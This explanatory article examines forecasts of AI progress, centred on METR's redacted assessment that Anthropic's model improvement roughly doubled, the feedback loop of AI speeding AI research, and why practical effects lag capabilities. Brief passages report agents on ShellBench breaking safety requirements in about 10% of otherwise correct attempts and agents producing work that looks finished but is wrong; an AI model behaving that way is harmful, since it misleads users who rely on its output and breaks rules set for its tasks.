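By the time METR finished, Anthropic had three models better than any the public had seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October. Outsiders couldn't assess all three by waiting for their release, because Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

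Without the unreleased models, thezvi points out, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. A company that jumps half a year ahead of its old trend will still be half a year ahead two years later, while one whose pace has doubled will be two years ahead by then. The unreleased models fit a faster pace better than a single jump, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. An outsider who knew only the 1.7-fold estimate would have had nearly the right rate, but less reason to expect it to last.

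Research methods are hard to infer from outside a laboratory. Epoch AI warns that estimates of algorithmic progress could change nearly tenfold if some of their statistical assumptions were different. Much of the apparent progress may come from better training data, or from a few methods that help most in very large training runs. A laboratory can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time, while outsiders mostly have to compare finished models that differ in many ways.

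### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

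According to METR's account, as reported by thezvi, METR staff saw benchmark scores for internal models, training compute figures, spending on AI agents and surveys of how much AI was helping each team. They also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's assessment that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

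The interval covers the statistical error in one version of the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, although 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that almost every version came out near two. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. According to 80,000 Hours, METR also raised the possibility that Anthropic was catching up. A company that is catching up can improve quickly for a year and then slow down once it draws level, so the lower figure deserves considerable weight in forecasts of the best model from any developer.

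Toby Ord also reached 1.4, by allowing for a one-off gain from Mythos's much larger training run. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark trend wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion. This describes METR's reasoning fairly, but most of the other evidence is confidential, so readers can't judge how well it counters Ord's argument.

METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with it, but some disagreement remained.

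METR also listed ways it could be wrong, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. The acceleration would be smaller than it looks if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline, was unusually slow. It would be larger than it looks if AECI misses some practical gains, as METR thinks it sometimes has. For instance, AI's mathematics scores were not rising much faster even as AI began to resolve famous open problems.

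### What outsiders can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that wasn't already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say when they depended on redacted material.

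Anthropic redacted the detailed description of METR's data and its analysis of possible bottlenecks, along with most of the reasoning about how much of the acceleration came from AI. These redactions matter more than those in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four companies. With a few exceptions noted in that report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

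Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

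His argument about risk is reasonable, but it leaves forecasters with evidence they can only partly check. They can compare Anthropic's public scores with those of other companies. 80,000 Hours reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli did so expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but came away convinced. Outsiders still have to trust METR's reading of what caused the acceleration and how long it might last, though METR says the evidence has several plausible interpretations. Even METR considers this less than ideal. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic.

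According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their change of mind is therefore informative, since they had not set out to confirm this result. But the same few people selected and interpreted the evidence for everyone else, so forecasters who revised their dates because of this report add little independent confirmation.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

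METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That matches the AI Futures Project's figure of a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Forecasters call this factor AI research acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

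Anthropic employees report a much larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

People can be much faster at their jobs without speeding up research as much, because research also needs computation for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

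progress in software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

If experiment compute stays the same, the formula gives the following results.

| Effective increase in research labour | Increase in the pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 4-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 12-fold | 3.9-fold |

The second row matches METR's (2026) guess, published in July, that research would go twice as fast when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. The last row is above the top of METR's range for Anthropic's total acceleration. Either the employees overestimated how much AI helps them, or they were describing the parts of their work where it helps most.

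The measure of productivity also matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were each contributing eight times as much code, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some of the extra code may contribute little to research, and METR's July note suggests that people may write some of it simply because coding with AI is fun.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to be just as well off if AI vanished but every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in one. Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

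Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the gain. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computation for their experiments, because extra ideas are little use if nobody can test them. He calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. As a rough calculation, if labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of their combined gain. If that combined gain is the 80% that METR credited to AI, AI's own share is 55% of 80%, or 44%.

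METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because Tadepalli is talking about the computation for experiments. But his argument rests on what Anthropic had an incentive to buy, and outsiders can't see what it bought. AI also arguably caused the extra spending indirectly, by making experiments more worthwhile. The distinction matters to forecasters because an acceleration that needs ever more computation will fade if the company can't keep buying it.

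### A small error in the feedback loop

If AI speeds up AI research, better AI arrives sooner and may speed up research further. A long-term forecast depends more on the strength of this feedback loop than on the current pace of progress.

Suppose Anthropic now makes progress at twice its old pace, and each year's worth of progress at the old pace multiplies the speed of research by a constant *g*. In the first six months, the company makes one year's worth of progress. Its speed over the next six months is then 2*g* times the old pace, so it makes *g* years' worth of progress, and so on. The table updates the speed every six months.

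| *g* | Progress after one year | Progress after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.0 | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 1.1 | 2.1 years | 4.7 years |
| 1.3 | 2.3 years | 7.1 years |
| 1.5 | 2.5 years | 13.7 years |

If *g* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, and research slows down; if *g* is above 1, research keeps accelerating. In July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper for METR on whether the feedback could be strong enough to keep research accelerating.

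After one year, all five results fall within the interval that METR gave for the past year, 1.5 to 2.8, so a measurement that imprecise could hardly distinguish them. After two years, the highest is almost four times the lowest. A forecaster who chose the wrong value could already be off by years before the data showed which one was right.

80,000 Hours describes a future in which two years' worth of progress takes one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. The speed doubles with every two years' worth of progress, which corresponds to a *g* of about 1.4. METR said it couldn't rule out a much faster pace within six months, but it did not measure the strength of the loop.

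The real value of *g* may also change over time. AI might help greatly with programming until most of it is automated, then help less until it can also choose good experiments. An estimate of *g* from one period could be badly wrong for the other.

### What could slow the loop?

Computing power is one limit on AI progress. Under Tadepalli's formula, doubling research labour without adding compute for experiments speeds up progress by only about half. Anthropic and OpenAI have avoided this problem by increasing their compute faster than the rest of the world, but Epoch AI notes that they can't do so forever. Once they use a much larger share of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend more on how quickly new chips can be built. Capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, so increasing it much faster would require dramatic economic changes.

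METR saw no evidence that limits on training compute, experiment compute, data or algorithmic progress would stop further gains in the next 12 months. This only partly supports the expectation of continued acceleration. Epoch AI is talking about the next few years, so both could be right. METR also changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and outsiders can't follow its reasoning because Anthropic redacted it.

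Another limit is the work that AI can't yet speed up. If programming takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55% as long, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Even instant programming would only double the pace. One guess, in a post on Redwood Research's blog from before the recent acceleration, was that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, partly because much of that code would have little value.

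METR replies that AI is spreading into the rest of the work. It reports that AI still can't make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But researchers described "signs of life" in several of these areas, and one told METR that his colleagues had found very promising directions by giving Claude many ideas to try. If AI also takes over the slow half of a job, the twofold limit no longer applies.

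Research may also get harder as the easy improvements run out. METR had expected this to prevent a large acceleration unless the company greatly increased other inputs, and was surprised not to find strongly diminishing returns. A year of rapid gains is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but researchers could also produce such gains by using up a limited stock of good ideas more quickly.

### Just under a factor of two

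Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold at the point where its research would make two years of progress in one. By then, it planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development more closely. In its August 2026 risk report, which covered the period to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

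The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says its central estimate was an acceleration of just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

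In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. It also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for any of these methods to detect, yet it allowed a public statement of "less than 2". A forecaster who read only that statement might have assumed the figure was 1.3 or 1.5.

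Anthropic has since changed its position. According to 80,000 Hours, the company says in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It was still evaluating the implications.

A laboratory can have private data and still analyse it poorly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, which had concluded that AI automating research posed very little catastrophic risk. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with questions that METR considered too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own view partly on tests it had run on the model.

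### Do insiders make better predictions?

Insiders seem to have judged how much AI was speeding up research this year better than some outside specialists did. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold, thezvi reports, whereas Anthropic put it at 1.5-fold or more in September. METR's November estimate was more consistent with Anthropic's figure, and Greenblatt has since said that he was seriously wrong. But Anthropic was using its own data to estimate a speed-up that had already happened, and METR's check relied on much of the same data. This is good evidence that inside access helps people assess current progress, but weaker evidence that it helps them predict what comes next.

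Laboratory leaders' predictions with specific dates have been both too fast and too slow. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would write all the code for software engineers within a year, according to Shibu (2025), *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. By mid-2026, Anthropic said AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software, according to Tom's Hardware. Progress was therefore slower than he predicted even at a company that builds these tools and uses them heavily, and most other software companies were probably further behind.

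The forecast was still much closer than one that AI would write only a small share of the code. Its implications for engineers' jobs were further off. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks to Claude. Writing code is only part of an engineer's work, and someone still had to direct and check what Claude wrote.

Amodei underestimated demand. Anthropic had planned for roughly tenfold growth a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 it grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold. That is about threefold growth in a quarter, compared with about 1.8-fold under a steady tenfold plan, so demand at the end of the quarter was about 1.7 times what the plan implied. This was a serious error, and it left Anthropic short of computing power. *Anthropic CEO*, an article that relays CNBC's reporting, misreads the annualised rate when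 it says that demand was eight times higher than the company had projected.

These two errors fit different incentives. A bold prediction about AI-written code advertises Anthropic's products and does the company little harm if it comes true late. A growth plan commits the company to expensive chips, so managers have reason to be careful. A company's spending is probably a better guide to its real expectations than its chief executive's remarks at an event, although a planned budget also reflects how much risk the company is willing to take.

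Commercial and political motives can lead laboratories to overstate or understate their progress in public. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic published unaudited figures on how fast Claude was improving its own development only days after filing to go public. Claims of rapid progress can attract investors and add weight to a company's warnings to governments. But admitting that AI had doubled the pace of research would have meant that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, and could have invited regulation. Because these motives push in both directions, a forecaster can't correct for them by adding a fixed number of months to every date a laboratory gives.

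The record is also too small to judge how well insiders forecast as a group. Journalists tend to remember striking predictions, and most of the staff who might forecast best never publish their predictions. Some longer-term predictions are still open, including OpenAI's plan for an AI researcher by March 2028. In a fair test, laboratory staff and outsiders would answer the same questions on the same day, with a probability for each answer, and the staff's answers would stay sealed until the questions resolved.

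### When progress depends on a decision

Even someone with full access to a laboratory's data would have to predict what its leaders will do. Companies paused some of their work and withheld some models in 2026, and on 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. METR was midway through its study at the time, and still found in October that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its old pace.

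A call to slow down may therefore have little immediate effect. Anthropic said in June that it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that others could verify. On this view, the chance that one company slows down depends on what several others, and perhaps several governments, decide. Knowing about chips and training methods is little help in estimating that chance.

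Many forecasts avoid the problem by assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development, as the AI Futures Project did in November. To turn such a forecast into an overall probability, one also needs the chance *s* of a slowdown:

*P* = (1 − *s*) × *p*₁ + *s* × *p*₂,

where *p*₁ is the chance of reaching a milestone by some date without a slowdown and *p*₂ is the chance with one. Suppose that two forecasters agree on 60% and 10% for these. If one thinks a slowdown has a 10% chance and the other 50%, their overall forecasts are 55% and 35%. They agree completely about the technology and differ by 20 percentage points.

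Scoring only the cases without a slowdown can be unfair too, because companies are more likely to pause when their models alarm them. Imagine that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that if nobody pauses, a milestone arrives on time in 90% of the fast cases and 30% of the slow ones. The correct forecast without a pause is then 60%. If companies pause in half of the fast cases and none of the slow ones, only a third of the remaining cases are fast, and the milestone arrives on time in 50% of them overall. A forecaster who correctly said 60% would appear to have overestimated the pace of progress.

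Halting progress and delaying a release affect different forecasts. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, a two-week halt to all progress lowers it by only about half a point. Withholding the best model for three months can leave the best public score about 3.5 points lower than it would have been. But the company may still use that model for its own research, so models can keep helping to build better models while the best public score stays the same.

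## Why do forecasts of AI's practical effects go wrong?

A forecaster who knew exactly how capable the next models would be could still badly misjudge their effects, because people first have to find a use for a model, pay for it, check its output and often rearrange their jobs around it. In October 2026, Todd compared the previous 18 months of AI forecasts with events and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had expected too little progress, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. The writer Richard Hanania agrees that the predictions of rapid improvement were right, but he questions the separate predictions that AI would transform the world, asking where the growth and job losses are.

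### From ability to effect

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how someone can be right about ability and wrong about effect.

| | What happens | What the forecaster expects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working time spent on tasks AI can help with | 50% | 50% |
| Share of firms that use AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of suitable tasks for which their staff use it | 50% | 100% |
| Time saved on each of those tasks | 30% | 30% |
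| Working time saved overall | 1.5% | 9% |

The forecaster knows exactly what AI can do and how much time it saves, yet the forecast is six times too high.

Poor reliability is one reason people don't use a capable model. METR's main time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that real tasks often require 95% or more. For the best models of early 2025, the horizon was about an hour at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%. If the curve relating success rate to task length kept the same shape, the horizon was about three minutes at 95%.

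Newer agents still have this problem. ShellBench, a test built from records of real agent use, includes emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays TechCrunch, researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. About 10% of the attempts that produced a generally correct result still broke a safety requirement. The researchers didn't test the companies' own consumer products, which might do better.

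Many jobs also lack a clear test of success. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has worked well in mathematics and programming. It is harder to use when people can't say exactly what a good result would be, or have to wait a long time to see one, as when they decide what to research next. A model can therefore improve quickly at the parts of a job that are easy to check and slowly at the rest.

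A person has to check any work that a computer can't. In this example, a task takes an employee an hour, and explaining it to an agent takes five minutes. If the agent fails, the employee notices during the check and does the whole task by hand. The table shows the average time the employee spends.

| Agent's success rate | If checking takes 10 minutes | If checking takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
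| 25% | 60 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 50% | 45 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 95% | 18 minutes | 38 minutes |

An agent that succeeds half the time saves 15 minutes if its work is quick to check, but wastes five minutes if checking is slow. A benchmark would give the agent the same score in both cases.

People also don't always notice when AI fails. Tech Trenches' *If AI Writes It and Nobody Reads It, What's Your Job?* describes an experiment with 758 consultants at the firm BCG. On tasks that GPT-4 could handle, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and did better work. On a task chosen to be just beyond its ability, 84.5% of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who were also advised how to prompt it. GPT-4 is now very old, but newer models can also produce work that looks finished but is wrong.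 OpenAI's researchers still have this problem with their agents, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Cost is a further barrier. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at public prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay public prices for its own models, but its customers do, and few could spend that much on each employee. What AI does inside an AI company is therefore a poor guide to what it will soon do elsewhere, although the price of a given level of ability has tended to fall quickly.

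### Ten years of AI in radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years are now up, and hospitals want more radiologists than before, even though software has matched or beaten radiologists in many narrow tests, such as spotting a particular disease on a particular kind of scan. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI widely, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that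 he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

In a study Mousa cites, radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. The rest went to work such as talking to patients and other doctors, and teaching. If software did all of the image reading instantly, a radiologist could handle at most 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6, times as many cases. In practice the gain is smaller, because software often does worse at hospitals whose scans it wasn't trained on, and because regulators and insurers usually want a doctor to take responsibility for the result. Doctors also order more scans when scans are faster and cheaper, which can use up whatever time the software saves.

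Hinton forecast what AI would be able to do, but his advice was about jobs. A doctor who ignored him and began training in radiology in 2016 would have qualified during a shortage of radiologists. These figures are from 2025, so they don't show how the much stronger models of 2026 will affect radiologists.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

Programming looks easier to forecast, since programmers took up AI early and no regulator has to approve their code. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5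 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR then compared how long tasks took when AI was allowed and when it wasn't. Because the assignment was random, any large difference was probably due to AI.

METR also collected predictions. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that would take an hour without AI.

| | Effect of AI on time taken | A one-hour task takes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
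| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval for the result ran from 2% to 39% more time, so it excluded a speed-up. The outside experts had expected the tasks to take about half the time they actually took. Even after doing the work, the developers thought AI had saved them time, which is a good reason to be wary of the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report.

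On METR's own benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour. That is consistent with the trial's result. The developers in the trial knew their projects so well that they were hard to beat, and those projects had high standards for testing and documentation that a model couldn't easily learn from the code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they spent time writing requests, waiting for answers and correcting them.

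Sixteen people are a small sample, and the result may not apply to beginners or to new projects. Many of the developers also had little experience with Cursor. People sometimes slow down while learning a new tool and speed up later, a pattern called a J-curve. A talk published by AI Engineer discusses both this pattern and the developers' familiarity with Cursor.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

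| Developers | Effect of AI on time taken | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The new estimates suggest that AI had started to save time, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI.

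Because of this selection, the trial underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and doesn't affect the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer leaves 25 of the sped-up tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 17%. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

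METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase. At the most favourable end of the interval for returning developers, tasks took 38% less time with AI, which is what the machine-learning experts had predicted for the first trial. Those experts may have been roughly right about the size of the effect but a year or more too early, though the second trial is too weak to show this. METR is considering other designs, such as giving developers fixed tasks so that they can't choose what to leave out.

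### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

The gap between ability and effect should be smallest inside the AI companies, where the staff know the models well and spend heavily on them. In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared the companies' data on their own research with estimates based on benchmarks. Like Todd, he made those estimates by converting ECI scores into time horizons.

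| Company | Length of internal task completed 80% of the time | Benchmark-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 times as long, or about 9 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 times as long, or about 6 hours |

Naam raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's data implied to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools, so his adjustment favours the agents. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

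The data come mainly from two OpenAI posts. For the first, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long a human would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), updated the results. The success rates in the first two rows below are OpenAI's, as reported by TechRadar. The horizons in the other rows come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, using typical task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

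| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October matches Naam's 16 minutes. The match is partly luck, because this calculation leaves out his adjustments and uses a curve based on two points to extrapolate from hours down to minutes. But it suggests that his figure is reasonable.

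The same calculation supports part of the case against Naam. The 80% horizon hardly grew, as he says, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. It doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months METR has found on its benchmark. OpenAI's agents had become much better at long tasks but still failed too many short ones for the 80% horizon to grow much. The gap between benchmark-based estimates and OpenAI's implied horizon also depends on the success rate. At 50% reliability, Todd's benchmark-based estimate of 30 to 40 hours is about 14 to 18 times the implied horizon, roughly half the gap Naam found at 80%.

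Some of the remaining gap may come from how people define the length of a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains that METR's times are for people who know the field but are new to the particular task. OpenAI's September post refers only to the time a human would take. If its classifier based its estimates on a researcher who already knew the company's code, it would give the same task a much shorter length. Naam accepts that this difference could be as large as tenfold, which would cut his 33-fold gap for OpenAI to 3.3-fold. If horizons double every four months, the gap would shrink from 20 months of progress to about seven. Tenfold is the top of the range, and he is right that even that wouldn't close the gap completely.

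Another part of the 33-fold gap comes from extending the benchmark. Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of four hours is only 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, and the rest of the gap depends on the uncertain conversion from ECI scores.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs, but only 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. With an equal mix of these tasks, they would succeed 52% of the time. Four monitoring tasks for every coding task would raise that to 68% without any improvement in the model. Researchers who trust agents more may instead give them harder work, which would make progress look slower than it is.

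This uncertainty also affects judgements of the trend. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, interpreted OpenAI's earlier data as flat, while OpenAI described success rates as generally rising. Google's data cover only one period, so they cannot show a trend. But Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), fits Naam's picture, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" although AI was automating some of the work. METR reached a very different conclusion about Anthropic. The two companies may really differ, or they may be using different tests of what counts as acceleration.

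In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who argued that exponential growth in METR's horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench suggests AGI is close. The chart is a good answer to anyone who treats an hour on a benchmark as an hour of real work, but a weaker one to the claim that AI is improving exponentially, since OpenAI's own figures show rapid growth at 50% reliability.

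### Revenue, adoption and jobs

AI companies' revenue has mostly beaten the forecasts. In March 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to take in $29.4 billion in 2026. The Business Times put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The AI Digest's respondents also guessed far too low for 2025. People seem reluctant to predict that a company already making billions will triple or quadruple its sales in a year, and that caution has so far made their forecasts less accurate.

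Extrapolating from past growth can also mislead forecasters. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus criticises a projection that Anthropic's revenue would reach $2 trillion in 2030. He calls this reasoning the "trillion pound baby fallacy", because extending a newborn's early growth far enough would predict an absurdly heavy adult. Starting from $65 billion, Anthropic's revenue would need to double about five more times, or roughly once every ten months. It has recently grown much faster than that, but the difficulty is finding enough customers, since $2 trillion is almost 7% of the present US economy.

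Revenue is also a poor measure of AI's practical effects, because companies pay for AI while they are still trying it out. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue of $105 billion a year can transform both companies without showing up in national statistics, because it equals about 0.35% of a $30 trillion economy.

Forecasts of adoption are harder to score because they are rarely precise. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. So companies did start using agents more, at least the big ones, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

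Smaller firms are further behind. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% around spring 2031. If it instead followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, with log-odds rising at a steady rate, it would reach 50% around the end of 2029. Even then, the survey wouldn't distinguish firms that use AI for one task from firms that use it for everything.

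A large increase in activity can also lead to a much smaller increase in finished products. MIT Sloan describes research in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. A forecast based on the amount of code would have greatly overestimated the increase in released software. The additional releases may not have made users better off either, if few of them wanted the extra software.

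The most dramatic forecasts have been about jobs. In May 2025, Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Nothing close to this had happened by May 2026, the earliest date in his forecast, though the forecast runs until 2030. In an August 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but they did find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. These are roughly the workers Amodei was worried about. Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused, because interest rates and earlier over-hiring at technology companies also affected these jobs.

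### Slow spread, or a delay before rapid change?

Two explanations fit this record. One is that AI is spreading slowly, as earlier technologies did. When factory owners first adopted electricity, many replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove every machine. The economist Paul David showed that the large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's economic effects will also take decades, because people and organisations can only change so fast.

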